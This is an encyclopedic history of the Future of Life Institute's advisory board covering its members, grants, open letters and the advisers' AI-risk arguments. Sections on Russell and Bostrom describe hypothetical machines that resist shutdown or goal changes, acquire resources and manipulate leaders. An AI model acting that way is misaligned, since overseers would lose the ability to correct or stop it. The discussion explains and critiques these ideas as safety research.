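# The Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board since 2014

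## How the advisory board was formed in 2014 and what it was for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who researched developmental psychology at Boston University. The five govern the institute as its Board of Directors. FLI also published a list of outside advisers, which it called its scientific advisory board. In 2014 the advisers included Stephen Hawking, two film actors and a Nobel laureate in physics. Elon Musk was on the list by January 2015.

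An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Conn (2015), in *From the New Yorker Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia*, credited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the concept. Her wording, for FLI's website, was looser and covered anything that could destroy "civilization as we know it". The stricter definition excludes a collapse from which people later recover. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual tasks. It did not exist in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about its dangers.

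Three organisations were already working on existential risk: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. When Krakovna announced FLI on an online forum in June 2014, a reader asked how it would differ from them. She replied that it would differ mostly by doing outreach. MIRI had just said that it would keep to technical research and leave public outreach and strategic questions to the other groups, and FLI had volunteers, academic contacts, and Harvard and MIT nearby. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reproduced FLI's mission statement a week after the launch. The mission was very broad, committing FLI to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding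 life" and for "developing optimistic visions of the future". Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the seed money. FLI had no paid staff, and in January 2015 it still described itself as "volunteer-run", a phrase quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

### How Tegmark put the list together

The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates the founding of FLI to May 2014, but the name had appeared in print a month earlier. On 22 April, Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted a newspaper article in which Hawking, Tegmark, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the MIT physicist Frank Wilczek counted FLI among the few small institutes doing serious work on AI risk. By mid-June, all three of Tegmark's co-authors were on his advisory board at FLI.

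Tegmark probably recruited by going to people he already knew. Krakovna credited him with assembling the board. When another forum reader asked how FLI had got Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, she answered that both actors cared about science and the future, and that Tegmark already had connections with them. A third reader recalled Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark visiting MIRI while Tegmark was touring with his book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Tegmark had said he was thinking of giving more of his time to existential risk, and asked how he could help. The reader could not remember his own answer, only that he had asked for something much more modest than a new organisation with a stellar advisory board. It is unknown when Tegmark approached each adviser or exactly what he asked them to do.

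The public launch came on Saturday 24 May 2014, at seven in the evening, in an MIT auditorium. It took the form of a panel discussion, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", with Alda as moderator. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, gave each panellist a subject:

- George Church, a Harvard geneticist, had synthetic biology.
- Ting Wu, also a Harvard geneticist, had personal genetics.
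- Andrew McAfee of MIT had automation and its economic effects.
- Wilczek had near-term AI and autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack.
- Tallinn had long-term AI.

Two of the five subjects were directly about AI, and two more were about biology. Of the six people on stage, three were advisers (Alda, Church and Wilczek) and one was a founder. Wu and McAfee were guests, though McAfee's co-author, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, was later on the board.

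### What the advisers were supposed to do

The fullest account of the advisers' duties is a couple of sentences in Krakovna's announcement, dated 14 June 2014 on GreaterWrong, an archive of the forum. She named Russell, Church and Hawking as members. She wrote that the board was there for more than prestige, since the local members attended FLI's meetings and some of the others took part in projects remotely.

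FLI at that point consisted largely of brainstorming sessions, where Boston-area scientists, researchers and interested amateurs discussed possible projects, and of smaller groups that worked on particular ones. Krakovna mentioned projects such as improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. An adviser at Harvard or MIT could easily attend these meetings. Church and Wilczek seem the most likely to have done so, although she did not say who came or how often. Her "some" also allows for distant advisers who did neither. She was a founder writing to possible donors and volunteers, so she had good reason to present the board as a working body. Her description is believable for a handful of people but is weak evidence about the rest.

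One reader asked why Morgan Freeman was on a *scientific* advisory board. Another guessed that FLI had only one board and called it scientific because all but two of its members were scientists. Krakovna answered that Freeman was an experienced science communicator who could advise on science outreach. That is a sensible reason for an organisation whose main business was outreach to want an actor, but it fits Alda better than Freeman. Alda had hosted *Scientific American Frontiers* and had just chaired the launch, whereas no example of advice from Freeman in these first two years has come to light. When FLI published an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, The Register's *Hawking and friends* jokingly noted that Freeman had not signed it.

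When it welcomed Russell to its advisory board, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wrote that he would advise its research team on "safe trajectories for the development of advanced artificial intelligence". No FLI adviser seems to have had a published brief of that kind.

The advisers' public work in 2015 is easier to trace. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Brynjolfsson, "a member of the scientific advisory board", led an open letter on the digital economy. Worried that new technology would widen inequality, he and a team of economists and business leaders gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. Hawking, whom the institute called its advisor, explained the case for beneficial AI at a Google conference. This campaigning fits the outreach purpose well. However, the report mentions no meeting of the advisory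 board and no decision that the board made or reviewed.

Some advisers also had financial ties to FLI, which made them less distant from it than the term "outside adviser" suggests. In 2015 the institute gave out $7.1 million in research grants through a programme made possible by a donation from Musk. Its list of recommended grants includes $342,727 for Russell, $275,000 for the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. All three were on the advisory board by then, and their projects made up about 30 percent of the total. They were among the leading people in a tiny field, so they might well have won the money anyway. The institute counted 16 grant reviewers in its annual report but didn't name them, so it is unclear whether any adviser helped choose the recipients.

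### Advisers and directors

The advisers did not control FLI. Tegmark was president, and FLI reported that its unpaid directors and volunteers did most of the leadership and administrative work in 2015. FLI's *Our people* still lists the five founders as the directors.

The term "board member" has caused confusion from the beginning. Before the MIT launch, the Future of Humanity Institute advertised an event with "board members Jaan Tallinn, George Church, Alan Alda, and Frank Wilczek", although Tallinn was a director and the other three were advisers. FLI's own history uses "board members" to mean the founders. If a source only calls someone an FLI board member, it is therefore unclear whether that person governed the institute or advised it.

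### Who was on the list by the end of 2015

FLI seldom said when an adviser joined. The best substitute for a joining date is the earliest dated page that lists the person as a board member, which shows only that they had joined by then.

There is good evidence from around the launch for six advisers. The Oxford notice lists Alda, Church and Wilczek. It is undated, but it describes the 24 May event as upcoming. Krakovna's announcement three weeks later adds Hawking and Russell. The evidence for Freeman comes from questions under Krakovna's post, which are also undated, though people usually comment on a new post within days. The first firmly dated listing for him is in The Register on 12 January 2015.

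The *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014) described Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, as an "FLI advisory board member" in its report on a talk he gave at Harvard.

The date Musk joined is harder to establish. The earliest dated listing for him is The Register's article, which put him on the board with Hawking and Freeman, and there is no firmer evidence from 2014. Galef's November newsletter mentioned Musk three times without calling him an adviser, but this is weak evidence that he had not yet joined, because it mentioned Hawking and Russell in the same way and both had been advisers since June at the latest. Musk could have joined at any point up to early January 2015.

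The date Rossi joined can be estimated more precisely than any other member's. Siegel (2015) named her as an adviser on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Galef (2015) announced on 1 February, in *January 2015 Newsletter*, that she "has joined our scientific advisory board". Such announcements usually come soon after the event, so she most likely joined in January or shortly before.

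Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* is the first source to list Bostrom as a board member. It came out a few days after the open letter, so it dates from January 2015. The first listing with an exact date is in Conn's article of 17 November 2015. The evidence for Brynjolfsson's membership is FLI's annual report, published in February 2016, which describes his work as an adviser in 2015.

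No dated listing from 2014 or 2015 has been found for the remaining three people, the cosmologists Alan Guth and Saul Perlmutter and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Koch attended FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and has an entry in the participants' biographies, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, but so did dozens of people who never advised FLI. A later version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* describes a board of 14 as of 2017, thirteen men and one woman, and names Perlmutter. The fourteen people below match that count, with Rossi as the one woman. This suggests that the list is complete for 2017, but it does not show that these three were on the board two years earlier.

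| Adviser | Field | Earliest dated listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Around the launch** | | |
| Alan Alda | Acting, science communication | Before 24 May 2014, Future of Humanity Institute |
| George Church | Genetics | Before 24 May 2014, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Frank Wilczek | Theoretical physics | Before 24 May 2014, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Stephen Hawking | Cosmology | 14 June 2014, Krakovna's announcement |
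| Stuart Russell | Computer science (AI) | 14 June 2014, Krakovna's announcement |
| Morgan Freeman | Acting | Probably June 2014, replies to Krakovna; firmly 12 January 2015, The Register |
| **Later** | | |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | 26 November 2014, Galef |
| Elon Musk | Business (SpaceX, Tesla) | 12 January 2015, The Register |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | January 2015, Gizmodo; exact date 17 November 2015, Conn |
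| Francesca Rossi | Computer science (AI) | 15 January 2015, Siegel |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economics | February 2016, on his work in 2015, Future of Life Institute |
| **No dated listing up to the end of 2015** | | |
| Alan Guth | Cosmology | None |
| Christof Koch | Neuroscience | None |
| Saul Perlmutter | Cosmology | None; on the board as of 2017, Wikipedia |

### The overlap with Cambridge

Many of these people were also involved with CSER, which Rees had founded with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. On 6 May 2014, before FLI's launch, Moss (2014) described Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as members of CSER's advisory board. Church was a CSER adviser by the end of that month. CSER called Bostrom a board member that August in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), and later counted him among its advisers in *CSER advisors respond to the edge.org annual question*.

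Musk, too, appears at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) before he appears at FLI. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) had him on CSER's list by 1 September 2014, four months before his first dated listing at FLI. After he spoke at MIT that October, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* said he had joined CSER "several months ago". Both sources concern CSER and do not show that he was advising FLI in 2014.

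Six of FLI's fourteen advisers therefore also had a role at CSER. Bostrom, Church, Hawking, Musk and Russell were advisers there, and Rees was a founder. Tallinn had helped to found both organisations, and Tegmark advised CSER while running FLI. Krakovna called FLI a sister organisation of CSER, MIRI and the Oxford institute.

One of Krakovna's readers argued that there should be some debate between four such closely connected organisations working on the same risks, and asked whether FLI would work with intelligent people who disagreed with MIRI on important points. Krakovna asked what sort of questions he expected the groups to disagree about, which was reasonable but didn't resolve his concern. The shared advisers give that concern some weight, because two organisations could each have an endorsement from Hawking or Russell that reflected the same person's judgement.

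The other eight have no documented role at CSER in this period. Three of them, Guth, Perlmutter and Wilczek, are physicists like Tegmark, and two are the actors he already knew. Brynjolfsson is an economist, Koch is a neuroscientist, and Rossi is the board's second AI specialist.

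## Hawking, Musk and Russell from 2014 to 2018

Of the fourteen advisers, Hawking, Musk and Russell were the most active on AI, and most of FLI's early work on the subject involved at least one of them. Only Russell did AI research, and he worked out the technical side of the case while the other two drew attention to it. Musk also paid for most of the research that followed.

### The article of spring 2014

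Hawking and Russell published their view shortly before FLI's launch, in an article with Tegmark and Wilczek. An early version appeared online at the Huffington Post in April 2014, and the newspaper version, The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, followed on 1 May. Their starting point was *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas with Johnny Depp and, as it happens, Morgan Freeman. It was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, they wrote, but this would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued as follows:

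1. No physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain does. Human intelligence is therefore not a ceiling.
2. A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do so again. The four credited this idea to Irving Good, who had it in 1965.
3. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand.
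4. In the short term, the impact of AI depends on who controls it. In the long term, it depends on whether anyone can control it at all.
5. Hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes, FLI among them, was doing serious research on the problem, so people should ask what they could do now.

To support the last step, they imagined an alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI in more or less that way.

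The first step is hard to dispute, but it shows only that such machines are possible, not that anyone will build one or when. The second is less certain, because each redesign might bring a smaller gain than the one before. FLI later funded a project by Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, to study how far and how fast machine intelligence could grow past the human level. The larger gap is between the third step and the fourth. A machine that *could* manipulate leaders is dangerous only if something leads it to do so, and the four did not explain in the article what would. Still, they were asking for research, which even a modest chance of disaster justifies.

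They also mentioned nearer-term issues, including a proposed treaty against autonomous weapons, and cited Brynjolfsson and McAfee on the wealth and dislocation that AI might bring to the economy.

### Musk's demon and Hawking's interview

Musk was blunter. On 24 October 2014 he told a symposium at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* quotes more of his comparison, which refers to stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Musk also thought that governments should begin to regulate AI development, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. His point about control matches the fourth step of the spring article, but he gave an image, whereas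 Hawking and Russell had at least sketched an argument.

Hawking made his best-known statement in early December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the new version of his speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. He called such primitive AI very useful, but warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said full AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. This is the second step again, though more pessimistic. In the spring, he and his co-authors had written that AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but in the interview he said without qualification that humans would be superseded.

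The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less gloomy. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time", but he expected full AI within a few decades and accepted that it might conceivably destroy humanity, so he differed from Hawking mainly about the odds. Two days into December's coverage, Dowe (2014) wrote in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* that Hawking had revived the debate about machines taking over.

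### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers together with experts on law, economics and risk for a private conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to CSER (2015), Musk took part, CSER helped organise the conference and Tallinn paid for it. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that later funded FLI, thought the conference had attracted prominent people with no earlier record of interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the subject more seriously.

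An open letter followed, and more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The count eventually passed 11,000. The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes eight of the fourteen advisers: Bostrom, Brynjolfsson, Church, Hawking, Musk, Rees, Rossi and Russell. The signatories called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

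The letter is much milder than the spring article, although they share some text. Both state that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and both then express the hope of ending disease and poverty. The article followed this with a warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history, while the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls" and does not refer to extinction or superintelligence. The warning reappeared almost word for word in FLI's call for research proposals later that month, which the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) reproduces. The letter's milder wording probably made it easier for researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft to sign.

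Russell's main contribution was the research agenda attached to the letter. He is the first author of the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and his co-author Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They offered examples of worthwhile research and stressed that the list was not exhaustive. FLI's call for proposals grouped the computer science under four headings:

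- Verification asks whether the builders can prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets its formal requirements might still behave in unwanted ways.
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control concerns how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running.

The agenda also gave Russell some influence at the US National Science Foundation. According to Open Philanthropy, a programme director there contacted him, partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's own calls for proposals.

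### Famous outsiders and alarm

Critics complained that people like Hawking, a cosmologist, and Musk, who ran a car company and a rocket company, were frightening the public about a field they did not work in. HotHardware's reporter wondered whether Musk just wanted to provoke people. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its mocking Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking.

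FLI's best reply was the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of modern machine learning, as well as the founders of DeepMind and the president of the main AI researchers' association. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook. When Musk announced his donation that January, he said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. In July, Tegmark tried to distance FLI from the more lurid coverage, objecting in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

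This reply is only partly convincing, because the researchers had signed a letter about robust and beneficial AI, which someone could easily support while thinking Hawking's warning absurd. The signatures show that many specialists wanted safety research, but not that they expected AI to end the human race or agreed that building it was like summoning a demon.

### Russell's argument about wrong objectives

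Russell explained why a capable machine would do harm even without malice, a question the spring article had left open. A machine chooses actions according to how well they serve the objective it has been given. If that objective omits something people care about, the machine will sacrifice it whenever doing so helps achieve the objective. A more capable machine will find more opportunities to do this. In his grant abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, Russell wrote that when the objective is misaligned, improving the machine's decision-making "may lead to worse outcomes for the human race".

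A driverless taxi is a simple example. Its designers tell it only to reach the airport in as few minutes as possible. The people in the city also care about danger to others, which the table, using invented numbers, converts into minutes so that it can be added to the travel time.

| Plan | Journey time | Danger to others | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main road within the speed limit | 30 | 0 | 30 |
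| Main road, speeding | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Along the pavement | 15 | 1,000 | 1,015 |

A weak planner finds only the first plan, which takes 30 minutes and harms nobody. A better one also finds the second plan and chooses it because it takes only 22 minutes. The best planner finds the third. Each improvement makes the taxi better at its assigned task but makes the result worse for the city. If the designers had told it to minimise the true cost, all three planners would have chosen the main road within the speed limit.

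Forbidding the taxi to drive on the pavement would prevent only that one harm. The designers would have to think of every other harmful plan in advance, and a machine more intelligent than they are will find plans they have missed. They could also watch the taxi and correct it after its first mistake, which is a good answer for taxis but a weaker one for very capable systems, because a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to resist people who want to change that goal. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won one of FLI's grants to work on machines without this incentive.

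Russell proposed having machines learn what people want by observing them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In his version, the person and the machine work together towards the person's objective, which the machine does not know at the start. One difficulty is that people often fail to get what they want. Russell's summary gives the example of cancer, which nobody has cured. A machine should not conclude from this that people don't care about curing it.

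Hawking took up the same argument in October 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. He said that the real risk from AI was its competence, not malice. This was clearer than what he had told the BBC, because it explained why a superior machine might harm people.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk pledged $10 million to FLI in mid-January 2015. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it in a first round, and asked for short proposals by 1 March. The Future of Life Institute (2015) announced that applicants had sent about 300, requesting roughly $100 million in total, and that reviewers had invited full proposals from the strongest quarter. At the beginning of July, FLI named 37 winners.

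FLI put the total at about $7 million in its announcement that July and $7.1 million in its annual report, but at $6.5 million on its later page about the programme. The higher figure fits the known funding. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Together these come to just under $7.2 million.

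The award list is consistent with this. It includes $1.5 million for Bostrom's research centre and $448,807 for four conference and education projects, leaving just over $5.1 million for the other 32 winners, or about $160,000 each. Open Philanthropy later wrote that many of the projects had three-year budgets averaging about $60,000 a year. FLI therefore awarded about $7.1 million in 2015. It does not explain why this differs from the $6.5 million, which may be what it eventually paid out, since it made the grants one year at a time and warned that it might reduce or end some of them.

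Musk's conditions made Open Philanthropy's extra money more useful than its size suggests. FLI had to spend his $6 million evenly over three years, so it could not use all of it if it funded any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction. FLI kept the remaining $4 million or so of Musk's pledge for later. A second round of grants in July 2018 also drew on the pledge (Future of Life Institute, 2018). That round focused more narrowly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

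The first round of grants had mixed results. A year and a half in, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising, but it had also become more worried about researchers presenting their existing work as safety research. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell.

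### Grants to FLI's own advisers

Russell, Rossi and Bostrom were on the advisory board when they won their grants. Bostrom's grant raises the most questions. It was the only one for a research centre and was for the maximum amount FLI had advertised. FLI had told applicants for centre grants to expect significant feedback on their first proposals, which it generally did not give other applicants. Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, worked at the institute Bostrom directed.

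As safeguards, FLI had outside experts review the full proposals in confidence and a panel of scientists rank them. But neither its call for proposals nor its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) included a rule about conflicts of interest, and FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, as is normal in academic reviewing. This secrecy means that nobody outside can tell whether Dewey stood aside when Bostrom's proposal came up.

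Open Philanthropy was in a better position to judge, because its representatives attended the final panel meeting and one of its advisers, the AI researcher Dario Amodei, sat on the review panel. It concluded that the panel had consistently judged proposals on their quality. However, it had given money to the programme and let FLI's staff read its account before publication. Open Philanthropy published a long list of its own staff's ties to applicants, but FLI does not seem to have done the same for its advisers. Some applicants were also concerned about who was on the panel. None of this is evidence of favouritism, but FLI could have avoided the doubt by publishing a rule and saying who had followed it.

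### Weapons, principles and a film

One of the 37 projects, led by Heather Roff, examined what "meaningful human control" of weapons should involve. On 27 July 2015, before she had results, FLI released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Huddleston (2015) reported in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* that Musk and Hawking had signed it. Russell signed it too. The signatories expected such weapons within years and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet certain criteria. Their main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or rare raw materials, so they would become cheap once a major power started mass production, and terrorists and dictators would be able to buy them.

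This demand was more specific than anything in the January letter, and it did not depend on superintelligence. Someone who thought Hawking's fears about self-improving machines were far-fetched could still worry about small armed drones.

FLI's next large conference took place from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar in California. More than 100 researchers and other experts drew up 23 principles for AI, which Hawking, Musk and Russell signed. One principle is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Another is that AI systems that can improve themselves, a possibility Hawking and Russell had raised in 2014, should be subject to strict safety measures. The principles are not binding, and they are general enough for competing companies to accept.

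By then Musk had also co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before disaster struck, which was essentially what he had said at MIT.

In November 2017 Russell and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that acts out the quadcopter example. Swarms of palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with small explosive charges, first politicians and then students. At the end, Russell explains that the film combines existing technologies, and he asks viewers to help stop such weapons. Campaigners showed it in Geneva during a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The film is intentionally frightening, which makes it harder to say that only the non-specialists on the advisory board tried to alarm people.

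By October 2016, Hawking's tone had become more balanced. When he opened a new AI research centre in Cambridge that month, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. The four scientists had written much the same in 2014. Hawking died on 14 March 2018.

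## What the other advisers said about AI

As a group, the other eleven of the fourteen advisers and the astronomer Sandra Faber, who joined later, said much less about AI. Those who did speak agreed that it could do great harm, but they had different harms in mind. Five of them signed FLI's open letter of January 2015. The group's opinions appear mostly in books, articles and interviews unconnected to FLI, and the main exception is the launch panel of May 2014.

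### Bostrom's argument about goals

Russell showed how a machine with a badly chosen objective does damage. Bostrom had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any objective, even a silly one, gives a very capable machine reasons to resist its owners. He worked out this argument at Oxford two years before FLI existed, and it became the core of *Superintelligence*.

The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine can use for any end. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue this goal, however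 pointless it seems to us. He drew on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom added that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anybody who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them.

This reply works, though partly because Bostrom defined intelligence so narrowly. It shows only that such a machine is possible. He acknowledged that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

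The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists the usual three: self-preservation, goal preservation and the acquisition of resources. The sand counter has a reason to pursue each of them:

- If somebody switches it off, it will not finish the count.
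- If somebody gives it a different goal, it will stop counting, which is a bad result by the standard of the goal it has now.
- With more sensors and computers, it could count faster and check the total again.

The machine doesn't need to fear death or dislike people. Bostrom credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on this idea. Bostrom's own contribution was mainly to make it precise.

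He also gave exceptions. A machine whose goals extend only to the next minute has little reason to preserve itself. A machine might also change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. More generally, the reasons against resisting shutdown can outweigh the reason to resist, for instance if resistance would probably fail, or if the machine is uncertain what people want and treats being switched off as information about it. Russell's research depends on that last possibility. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a problem by default, but not to think the problem can't be solved.

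*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reported that Musk and Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, a dense book that became a bestseller, while many prominent AI researchers found its basic views implausible. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". One reason for doubt was that AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door. That was a fair point about timing in 2015, but it didn't address the argument about goals, and it is much weaker now.

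### Bostrom's later change of emphasis

In 2019 Bostrom still called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change (Al-Sibai 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). His next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people would live for if AI development went well. He remained optimistic, but told an interviewer that a superintelligence able to do everything would undermine much of what people consider the point of their lives (The Decoder, *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways than turning us into paperclips*). Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute attributed this to "administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy (Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

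The larger change came in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2026) rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He cited Russell, among others, for that comparison. Bostrom compared it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

In his first calculation, he assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the idea as accepting a "non-zero"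 chance of extinction, which understates how much risk the calculation would allow. The threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit, however. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33 percent.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also asked how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk declines. Waiting lengthens the average life as long as the remaining risk is above (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Below that level, more people die during the delay than the extra safety is worth. For a starting risk of 50 percent, his model gives these results:

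| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The second row has the longest delay because progress there is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to make it unnecessary soon. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the model's assumptions.

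His practical advice was more cautious. He suggested moving quickly until developers can build such a system, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, when they can test the actual system. He was wary of government-imposed pauses, since work might move to less careful countries or a temporary ban might become permanent. He preferred that a leading company use up its head start on safety work, although he admitted that current leads are only a few months.

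Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's main weakness is that it counts only the interests of people already alive. If everyone dies, its model includes the years they lose but not the lives of the generations who would have followed. *Superintelligence* ended by saying that reducing existential risk is humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. From that perspective, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes survival more likely, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. In the forum version of the paper, he explained that he had left out the impersonal analysis for reasons of length and might never write it. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, most likely his, adds that he would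 not endorse the narrower stance all things considered.

So Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier warning. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he had already considered whether to speed up or slow down superintelligence. Even so, the 2026 paper would leave a reader at least as worried about building it too late as about building it too carelessly, which is the main worry a reader would take from his 2014 book.

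### Weapons and engineered diseases

Wilczek had co-signed the spring 2014 newspaper article about superintelligence, but his main concern was weapons, which Tegmark had made part of his subject at the launch. In early 2015 he, Rees and Church contributed to an online collection of essays on machines that think, which makes their views easier to compare.

Wilczek's essay, *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, relies, as Bostrom had, on Hume's view that incentives drive behaviour and logic alone does not. He applied this to armed machines, whose builders will want them to notice threats and fight them well. If these qualities go even slightly wrong, they turn into paranoia and aggression. He thought this was the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, because armed forces have enormous budgets and feel that they must keep up with each other. In *Slaughterbots*, by contrast,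 the drones work exactly as intended and the danger is the people who send them. Although Wilczek was also writing about weapons, he feared what the weapons themselves might come to pursue, which is closer to Bostrom's concern.

He returned to the topic in *The Unity of Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He argued that the advantages of machines, such as speed and size, look permanent, while those of brains, such as self-repair, look temporary.

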